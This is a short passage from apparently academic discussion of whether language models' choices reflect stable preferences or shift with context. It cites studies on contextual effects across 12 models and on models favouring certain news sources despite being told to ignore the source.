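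*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports results that are harder to explain this way. Contextual cues substantially changed the choices of all 12 models tested, and neither larger model size nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect. The study also tested a theory of human choice in which context changes how heavily people weigh each feature of an option. Only a quarter of the model and cue combinations showed the predicted change in weights, so this theory does not explain most of the effects.

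The position would be wrong if a ranking or rule estimated in some contexts could predict choices in very different ones, even when neither the instructions nor the relevance of the options determined the choice. Khan, Amani and colleagues found some such evidence. Models kept favouring certain news sources even when the prompt told them to disregard the source, which is difficult to explain if the prompt alone determines what they choose.
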